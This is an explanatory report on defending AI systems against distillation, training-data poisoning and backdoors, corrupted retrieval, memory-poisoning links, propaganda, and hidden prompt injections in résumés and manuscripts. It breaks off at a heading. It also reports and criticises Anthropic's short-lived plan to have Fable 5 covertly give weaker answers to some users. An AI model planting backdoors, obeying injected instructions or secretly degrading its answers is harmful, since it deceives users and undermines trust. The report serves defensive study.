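Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that took someone else years to develop. The copier needs a huge number of answers, so usage limits and bans ought to work well against this kind of copying.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign, which it linked to Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. Uren puts it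 at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts.

The campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Many programmers use Claude more than that, so a daily limit strict enough to stop the campaign would also stop them. At the hypothetical price of $5 each, the accounts would have cost about $125,000, or less than half a cent per exchange. These are averages, and accounts that Anthropic closed early must have been used more heavily while they were open.

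An attack is hard to recognise from the content of a single request. One prompt like those Anthropic saw asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is an ordinary request. Such prompts are suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests.

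Bans had limited effect because the sellers replaced closed accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the copying among other customers' requests. Monitoring did give Anthropic an unusual view of the MiniMax campaign, because Anthropic detected it before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

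Anthropic's evidence for these accusations includes internet addresses and request data that it says match particular researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the copying improved anyone's model.

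In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect suspicious patterns and tools to find coordinated accounts. It shared technical clues with other AI companies and tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had used most. It also began developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy. But four months later, it reported a campaign bigger than the earlier three combined. Either the new measures didn't deter copying, or Anthropic had become better at finding it.

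The grey market may make copying even harder to detect. Its sellers record their customers' conversations and sell the records to companies that train models. A company that buys them doesn't need a Claude account. The requests come from real people with real questions, so they lack the repetition that batch-level monitoring is designed to detect. Uren doubts that the US government can do much about a market this profitable, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

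### Safeguards that users can't see

An attacker who sees a refusal learns that the request triggered a safeguard and can try another wording. A provider can avoid this by secretly giving a worse answer. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Fable 5, though it was targeting cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems for training large models, rather than copying as such.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model's 319-page system card included a paragraph on a safeguard for questions about advanced AI development. The safeguard would make Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user, whereas the biology and cybersecurity filters notified the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, and argued that it would avoid helping the people most willing to break the company's terms.

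Researchers objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access "appalling" and accused Anthropic of being against science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research.

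These objections hold even though the policy affects a small share of traffic. In a service with a million requests a day, 0.03% is 300 weakened answers, and the people who receive them can't tell a safeguard from an ordinary mistake. An honest researcher might waste days on bad advice and would have no reason to appeal. A secret safeguard also can't deter anyone. Anthropic described the policy in the system card, which warned determined copiers, but most ordinary users would never have seen it.

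The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It kept the restriction and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

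## What protects the information that AI systems learn from and retrieve?

Developers protect this information by filtering and tracing training data, checking retrieved sources against one another, and marking what their systems publish so that others can see where it came from. Bans and identity checks don't help much, because an attacker can corrupt this information without an account with the provider, just by publishing something that the AI system will read.

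### Training data

A large language model learns from hundreds of billions of words or more, mostly from the public web. That is too much text for any group of people to read. An attacker can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors because the testers don't know the trigger.

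*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. This held at every model size tested, while 100 documents were too few. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each learned from ordinary text mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which made large models seem safer because they learn from more text.

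| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard amount of training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Documents needed at 0.1% of the text | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |
| Documents that were enough in the study | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

Because the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, the attacker's development cost, C, doesn't rise as models grow. At a hypothetical $5 per document, poisoning the largest model would cost $1,250 instead of about $775,000. Developers therefore can't rely on clean text to dilute the poison. The attacker's gain, V, probably increases with model size, since larger models tend to have more users.

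The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In another experiment, the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant, so that the model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These are simple behaviours, though, and gibberish is easy to notice. A more complex behaviour might take more documents, and the leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiments also started with the poison already in the training data, whereas an attacker has to get it there. That can be cheap. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of two large collections of web images.

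#### Filtering and source tracking

If the attack needs a fixed number of documents, it is easy to calculate what a filter adds to its cost. A filter that removes a share d of the poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant

250 ÷ (1 − d)

documents for 250 to survive. That is 2,500 for a filter that catches 90%, and 25,000 for one that catches 99%. At $5 each, the cost rises from $1,250 to $12,500 or $125,000. But this assumes that the attacker can't learn what the filter looks for. Someone who finds a style of document that always passes pays the original price.

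Developers already filter web text for quality, but a well-written false document may pass. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures how much of the text that outsiders add to other people's web pages ends up in the training data after crawling, extraction and filtering. A filter that accepts a whole website because its articles are good could also let through text that strangers have added.

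Source tracking means recording where each document came from and when the developer collected it. The developer could then accept, say, no more than ten documents from any unfamiliar site, so an attacker would need at least 25 sites to plant 250. The records also help after an attack, because the developer can find everything else from the same source. But deleting those documents doesn't repair a model that has already been trained on them.

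#### Later training

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They didn't test whether backdoors survive the full process that turns a model into a commercial assistant, and they called earlier findings on this inconclusive.

More recent evidence is discouraging. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviour planted in the first stage of training survived later training on clean data. Because nobody can guarantee clean data, it describes monitoring the deployed agent's actions as a more practical defence. Limiting an agent's permissions helps against backdoors for the same reason it helps against hidden instructions.

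### Retrieved pages

Many assistants search the web before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The system adds the top results to the user's question and has the model write an answer from them. A planted page can therefore affect answers as soon as a search engine ranks it highly, without any retraining. Unreliable pages can also do this by accident, as when they led Google's AI summaries to suggest putting glue on pizza.

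*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which makes a model answer from each source separately and then combines the answers. For some questions it provides a proof of robustness, as randomized smoothing does for some images.

Suppose a visitor asks an assistant whether a town holds its market on Tuesday or Wednesday. The correct answer is Tuesday, but two of the ten pages the search returns are false. An ordinary assistant reads all ten together, so one false page could make the model disregard the others. With RobustRAG, the model reads each page separately and each page gets one vote, so the two false pages can add at most two votes for Wednesday, whatever they contain.

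| Answers from the eight honest pages | Lead for Tuesday | Result with two false votes for Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Tuesday, 1 Wednesday, 1 unclear | 5 | Tuesday wins 6 to 3 |
| 5 Tuesday, 2 Wednesday, 1 unclear | 3 | Tuesday wins 5 to 4 |
| 4 Tuesday, 2 Wednesday, 2 unclear | 2 | tie, so no guarantee |

The correct answer is certain to win if its lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of false pages. Researchers can check this on test questions, where they know which pages are honest. The visitor sees only the final answer and can't tell whether the guarantee applied.

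Voting doesn't work directly for open questions, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per source and keeps those that enough sources share. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without seeing the pages again. With the paper's usual settings and ten answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them. This blocks a false word that comes from only one page, but not one that comes from two. Raising the threshold to three would block that word too, but could also remove correct details that only two pages mention.

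Most of the published results are for one false page in ten. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and for 26–38% of questions with short written answers. They also ran real attacks, some of which succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary assistant, but none succeeded more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG. The defence had little effect on accuracy for most questions when there was no attack, but answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The tests used at most 100 questions from each dataset and models that are now old.

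RobustRAG makes attacks harder mainly by forcing an attacker to get several pages into the top results instead of one. The guarantee weakens as the number of false pages grows, and disappears when they fill half the results. RobustRAG also assumes that pages are independent, so if seven legitimate websites copy one mistaken news report, the vote confirms the mistake. Questions that require combining facts from several pages are also difficult, because no single page contains the answer.

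### Planted recommendations

Some assistants remember facts and preferences between conversations, so a single successful manipulation can affect many later answers. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to exploit this for advertising by putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

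Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. These were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Anyone could add such a button with a free, ready-made tool, so the attempts cost almost nothing.

Microsoft didn't measure how many of the 50 requests changed an assistant's recommendations. It did find that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. Copilot filters known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, and lets users view and delete what it has remembered, though this last feature helps only users who think to look. An assistant could also ask users before saving any preference that arrived through a link, so that they would see the manipulation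 as it happens.

Public exposure might deter these companies more than it would deter criminals, because a clinic or a law firm has a reputation to lose. Microsoft removed the names from its examples, so it did not publicly expose the companies it found.

### Published output

Content published by an AI system can later become training data or a search result for another system. Provenance records and watermarks help people and developers recognise where that content came from.

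A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file. It might show which camera or AI model produced a picture and how someone edited it afterwards. The signature depends on the contents of the file, so it no longer matches if someone changes the picture without updating the record. Forging a newspaper's record would require its secret key. But removing a record is easy, and many websites do it automatically when users upload files. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social media platforms, and only one told viewers that the video wasn't real. Provenance records are therefore better at proving that a picture is genuine than at exposing fakes.

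A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In a simple version for text, a secret key divides the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green words. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green words. Ordinary text should be about half green, so the evidence for a watermark in a text of T words with g green ones is

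z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

Suppose 140 of 200 words are green. Then z is about 5.7, and ordinary text would score that high less than once in ten million times. If an editor replaces half the words with ordinary ones, the green share falls from 70% to about 60%, and z falls to about 2.8. About one in 350 ordinary texts would score that high, which is too many for a reliable accusation. But in a text of 800 words, z is again about 5.7 when 60% of the words are green. Editing therefore makes a watermark harder to detect, but a long text may still contain enough evidence.

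Tests on real text support this. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked text. The detector could still recognise it with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, but needed an average of 800 tokens, which is much longer than a social media post.

Image watermarks have done worse against deliberate removal. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues used AI models to regenerate pictures containing an especially durable watermark. This removed 93% to 99% of the watermarks, while ordinary edits removed no more than 3%. The watermark would probably survive cropping or compression by a careless user, but not deliberate removal by someone with the right software.

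Neither method checks whether the content is true. A state news agency can sign its own propaganda, and a person can write a false article without using AI. People who run open-weight models can leave out the watermark.

### The Pravda network

The most disputed case of information manipulation is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots (*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Few people seem to read the sites directly. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them.

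NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each story in an innocent, a leading and a malign way, which produced 450 answers, according to UNITED24 Media. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of the answers and debunked it in 48%. Seven of the chatbots cited articles from the network.

#### Gaps in coverage

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic reply published in October 2025, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all those citations came in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories on topics reliable outlets hadn't covered. The paper concludes that the chatbots were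 mostly running into "data voids", topics with little trustworthy information, and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation.

This is a good explanation of when chatbots cite these sites, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A manipulator has good reason to choose topics that nobody else covers, or to invent an event so that no other coverage exists. The paper acknowledges that someone may create such a data void on purpose, and Lawfare, a website on law and security, argues that both accidental exposure and deliberate manipulation contribute. The 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, so they reveal little about how chatbots would handle other questions.

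#### The newest measurements

Later studies differ mainly in the questions they use. Greene and Shapiro (2026) ran the largest, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, putting 6,000 automatically generated questions to five leading models and collecting nearly 90,000 answers. Some questions came from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news about Ukraine. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models, using only topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) summarises a study by the think tank Demos, which collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions.

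| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | false stories from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, October 2025 | Kremlin claims, both well known and obscure | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | claims from one sanctioned organisation | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | topics with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |
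| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin propaganda themes | less than 10% |

The studies also count different things. GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim but warned the reader about it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral Large in 48%. That is about 20% and 34% of all their answers on these topics, which is still high. Greene and Shapiro found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine than for questions based on propaganda. People are therefore unlikely to get propaganda when they ask typical questions, but have a substantial chance of seeing an obscure false claim repeated if they ask about it.

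Breaking news can create a similar gap. In October 2026, a fake video accused a US Senate candidate of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated the video's false claims. The type of product also matters. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that when NPR and NewsGuard tested claims from China, Iran and Russia in August, chatbots debunked most of them, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

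*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. In 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones, the assistants cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, which is the opposite of what the data-void explanation predicts, so that explanation is incomplete. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and most of the rest were to overt Russian state media and institutions.

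The answers were generally factual, so the main problem was that the assistants rarely identified state-owned sources. Citations of hostile sources didn't increase before the election, so the researchers blamed the assistants' choice of sources more than a coordinated campaign. Developers could fix much of this by labelling state media and choosing sources as carefully in Russian as in Latvian, without having to identify any secret network.

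Blocking known propaganda sites has a more limited effect. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but a claim that has spread to other websites can still reach the model when the original source is blocked.

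Most of this evidence concerns what chatbots find when they search rather than what they learned in training. Pravda content could plausibly enter through training too, because DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's references, and many developers train on Wikipedia. To separate the effects of search and training, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search turned off.

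#### The manipulator's cost

None of these propaganda studies measures what the manipulator spent. Carlini and colleagues' $60 is the cost of getting material into image collections, and Souly and colleagues counted documents, not dollars. The number of articles is a poor measure of spending because a program can copy articles very cheaply. The Pravda network's 3.6 million articles in 2024 would have cost $36,000 at one cent each, or $3.6 million at $1 each.

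The cost of changing one person's answer depends on both the campaign's budget and how often real users ask the relevant questions, which AI companies know much better than outside researchers do. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so heavy spending isn't evidence of success.

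## What protects people's rights when an AI system is attacked?

Developers can limit what a model reveals about the people in its training data, check that a face or voice belongs to a live person, and have humans review automated decisions. These defences protect privacy, identity and fair treatment, but none is complete, and some restrict honest users' rights.

### Personal data in a model

An attacker may try to find out whether someone's record was in the training data, or to make the model repeat it. Differential privacy limits both attacks through a mathematical guarantee that training would probably have produced much the same model if any one record had been left out.

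Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, and an attacker wants to know whether Anna's record is among them. Let D be the data with her record and D′ the same data without it. The training procedure M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

for every set S of possible models, and also when D and D′ swap places. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

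With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any model the attacker sees is at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely with Anna's record as without it. If the attacker starts out 50% sure that Anna's record was used, the odds are 1 to 1, and seeing the model can raise them to at most 2.72 to 1, which is 2.72 ÷ 3.72, or 73%. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. These limits hold however much computation the attacker uses, whereas most defences for AI systems only make an attack harder.

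The guarantee doesn't stop a model from learning facts about groups. If the model shows that the disease is common in one village, an attacker can infer that Anna, who lives there, is more likely to have it, even if the hospital left her record out.

#### What the guarantee costs

In the usual method, the training program calculates how each example would change the model's parameters and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds up the changes from many examples and mixes in random noise, which hides the contribution of any one example.

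Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. When released in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model with such a guarantee for all of its training. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. Each training step combined about 518,000 passages, because the same amount of noise distorts a larger total less.

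An ε of 2 would let an attacker go from 50% to 88% certainty that a passage was in the training data, which is a fairly weak limit. The protection against extraction is much stronger. Suppose a passage contains a random six-digit code. If the model was trained without the passage, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. Training on the passage can raise that chance to at most about 7 in a million.

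However, the guarantee applies to each 1,024-token passage rather than to each person. Google's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. With three copies, the standard calculation multiplies ε by three, and the attacker's chance of guessing the code could be as high as 400 in a million. With seven copies, the calculated limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. These are worst cases rather than estimates, but the guarantee gives little protection to someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages.

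Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the model had memorised its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate copying, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy copied some passages. The test counts repeated text but doesn't measure harm to people, which depends on whether the text is, for example, a recipe or someone's diagnosis.

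The loss of accuracy was large.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, same size, no privacy guarantee | GPT-2, slightly larger, much older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, Sinha and colleagues estimate that private models are roughly five years behind ordinary ones. A hospital might accept that for a model that sorts patient records, but few people would choose a chatbot that far behind.

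A cheaper option is to start with an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning. This protects the hospital's patients if their records appear only in the fine-tuning data. It doesn't protect people whose information is in the original training data, and calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, Sinha and colleagues warn. Neither option protects information that reaches the system after training, such as the files an agent opens or the conversations a provider stores.

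### Faces and voices

Banks and government agencies often check identity online. The software typically examines a photograph of an identity document, compares the face on it with a selfie, and checks that the selfie shows a live person. This last check, called liveness detection, is meant to catch people who hold up a printed photograph, replay a video or wear a mask. Passive systems analyse an ordinary selfie, while active ones require the person to blink or move their head.

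Testers measure two error rates:

missed attacks = attacks accepted ÷ attacks attempted

false rejections = genuine people rejected ÷ genuine people who tried

Test reports call them APCER and BPCER, respectively. As with filters, neither rate means much without the other. So when NIST evaluated 82 algorithms in 2023, it held one rate at 1% and compared the algorithms on the other, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*.

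The US Department of Homeland Security has since tested 18 commercial systems. Three of the six active systems caught enough attacks to meet the department's threshold, but only one of the 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table shows three of the better results.

| System | Missed attacks | False rejections |
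|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | below 0.5% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Unnamed active system | 0% | about 6% |

The department kept the suppliers anonymous, but Paravision and Idemia identified themselves. Suppliers with bad results have no reason to do the same, so a bank may be unable to find out how its own system performed. The next round will include deepfake detection, and the department plans to name the suppliers in the round after that (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*).

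#### Who gets rejected

False rejections accumulate because a genuine person has to pass every check. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) describes a Homeland Security evaluation of 3,024 combinations of document, face and liveness checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, about the same as three independent checks that each accept 77%. Fewer than 1% of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC sells testing services, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need them, but a department official reported similar results. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* quotes him as saying that only 5% of combinations accepted at least 90% of legitimate users.

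In the department's 2024 test, active liveness checks made errors for 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, had 3,991 people try five complete identity checks on their own phones. The systems' false rejection rates ranged from 10.5% to 53.1%. One system wrongly rejected 15.8% of participants overall, but more than 21% of Black participants and more than 21% of people with the darkest skin tones. Two systems showed no significant differences between groups, but the margin of error was wide. The best system could have wrongly rejected 7% of one group and 14% of another, and the researchers would still have classed it as equitable.

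Lighting and phone model can also affect how often liveness systems reject genuine people. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive liveness systems on photographs of 634 volunteers. Suppliers had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine people. On average, the systems rejected 4% in office light with staff helping, 8% when volunteers followed an app's instructions alone, and 14% in low light. In low light, one system rejected 66% of people photographed with an iPhone 14 and 4% of those photographed with a Samsung phone. The study included no attacks, so its results can't show whether the systems that accepted the most people also accepted the most impostors.

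These technical error rates don't measure how many people lost a benefit or couldn't open a bank account, or how many passed on a second try. Fatima and colleagues also left out participants who gave up partway, some for technical reasons, and those may be the people such checks exclude most often.

#### Cloned voices

Voice checks are less secure. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, set a voice check to accept only one in 10,000 ordinary impostors. Cloned voices still passed between 43% and 83% of the time, depending on the cloning program.

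A separate detector for synthetic speech worked much better on the cloning programs that had supplied its training data than on eight others. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where missed attacks and false rejections are equally common, was 0.83% for the first group and 24.84% for the second. The second test used only 326 recordings, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance. Other defences have failed similarly when developers tested them only on familiar attacks.

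Commercial systems have the same weakness. In *From One Stolen Utterance*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a national bank's voice check with clones made from a single short recording of each person. The clones got into the accounts of more than 69% of the test victims within three attempts, so locking an account after three failures would not have protected most of them. The success rate was 3.2% higher with women's voices than with men's.

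People can change a stolen password but not their voice, and many have recordings of themselves online. Hong and colleagues recommend combining voice with other evidence of identity. If a cloned voice passes 83% of the time but the attacker also has the customer's phone in only 1% of cases, requiring both cuts the attacker's success rate to about 0.8%.

### Hidden text in job applications and scientific papers

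An attacker can also mislead an AI system that judges other people's work. In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on a public preprint site that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Some of the instructions asked only for a positive review, while others gave a detailed framework for the assessment. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed instructions worded differently. It found none in published, peer-reviewed papers, though authors could have removed the text before publication.

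Publishers had no common policy on AI in peer review. Elsevier banned it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if reviewers disclosed it. If reviewers ignore a ban, attackers can still target the AI systems they use.

Evidence on whether the hidden instructions work is mixed. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real instructions and found no clear effect. The model still listed the paper's weaknesses, and it would have given a high rating without the instruction. More carefully written instructions worked better. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted peer review, describes an experiment with 26 rejected conference papers and four commercial models in which hidden text reliably changed the tone of the reviews. These experiments measure changes in an AI reviewer's output and don't show that an editor accepted a worse paper or rejected a better one.

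#### How common it is in hiring

The best evidence from real use comes from recruitment. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés for hidden text and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The résumés came from the recruitment company hireEZ, which helped write the paper and uses the detectors in its products. More than 90% of the hidden text consisted of keywords, such as lists of skills, with no instructions. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common in hiring. In the dataset with the longest history, the flagged share peaked at about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

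General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did badly because most look for commands. One caught 5% of the résumés with hidden text. Another caught 87%, but only by flagging nearly every applicant. Zhang and colleagues therefore built two detectors that look for text a person can't see. The one that is cheaper to run checks font size, colour and contrast, then uses a language model to check anything suspicious. The other uses a model to find differences between the extracted text and a picture of the page.

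| | Cheap detector | Expensive detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Average time | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Share of flags that were correct | 86.1% | 92.7% |

If 86.1% of the cheap detector's 2,030 flags were correct, about 280 of the flagged applicants had done nothing wrong. Typical causes of these false flags were decorative text in a background colour and fragments left behind by a file converter. An employer who automatically rejected every flagged applicant would reject these people because of how their files were formatted or converted.

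Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound. Correcting for false flags lowers it to about 0.9%, but the detectors may have missed many cases. The researchers checked 100 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no hidden text. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

#### Fairer ways to respond

Employers could reduce wrongful accusations by requiring both detectors to agree. In a manual check of 100 résumés that both had flagged, every flag was correct. But this rule would miss nearly 30% of the cases that at least one detector found, so a person could review those separately. Reviewing all 2,030 flags at five minutes each would take about 170 hours, an average of three seconds per résumé in the collection.

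An employer could also have the AI score only what is visible on the page, which would remove the advantage of hidden keywords and commands without accusing anyone. *ChatGPT* warns that reading pages as images can be expensive at scale and depends on accurate text recognition, though 1.3 cents per résumé is cheap compared with a recruiter's time. *ResumeShield* (2026) instead tries to keep applicants' text out of the part of the prompt that contains instructions. That addresses hidden commands, but the AI could still count a hidden list of skills in the applicant's favour.

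None of these defences helps when the manipulation is visible. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Clear writing is a legitimate advantage, and human reviewers respond to it too. Rewriting becomes a problem when authors keep revising a paper and testing it on an AI reviewer until the same weak evidence gets a better score.

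Human review can catch some of the errors caused by hidden text, but only if the reviewer reads the original document. A recruiter who sees just a score or a summary will repeat those errors. Reading a sample of applications before seeing the AI's scores would also show whether the scores make sense.

An appeal helps an applicant whom a detector has wrongly flagged, provided the employer explains the rejection. It does little for someone who lost a place to a cheat, because that person has no way of knowing it happened. Only the employer can find such cases, for example by rescoring past applications on their visible text. It could then contact anyone who would have made the shortlist.

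### How the defences affect honest users

Providers of AI systems also defend themselves by storing conversations, checking identities, refusing requests and closing accounts. Each of these measures can infringe the rights of people who have done nothing wrong.

#### Stored conversations

When a provider discovers a jailbreak, it can search stored conversations to find out who had already used it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' conversations for 30 days. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so the stored conversations are a target for thieves, curious employees and governments.

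Limiting how long a provider keeps conversations reduces the damage from a theft, since 30 days of conversations is about a twelfth of a full year's. The limit also helps attackers who spread their requests over several months, because the provider will have deleted the earlier ones. A provider could delete most conversations within days and keep only flagged ones for longer. But most flags are false alarms, so the flagged conversations would mainly belong to innocent people and would need a time limit too.

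#### Identity checks

Identity checks make replacement accounts more expensive and make vetted access possible. But they exclude people without the right documents or phone, and discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist's source.

Suppose a service has a million honest users and 1,000 attackers. A check with the lowest rejection rate in Fatima and colleagues' study would turn away 105,000 honest users on the first try. Even if it stopped 900 attackers, it would reject more than 100 honest users for each attacker stopped. Letting people try again helps if their photograph was blurred, but helps less if the system works badly for their skin tone or phone.

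This is a good reason to ask for proof of identity only for the riskiest abilities, and to offer another route, such as a video call with staff. The other route has to be about as strict, or attackers will use it. Providers don't need to keep the images for long. The US agency in Fatima and colleagues' study required the identity companies to delete participants' data within 24 hours.

#### Wrongful refusals

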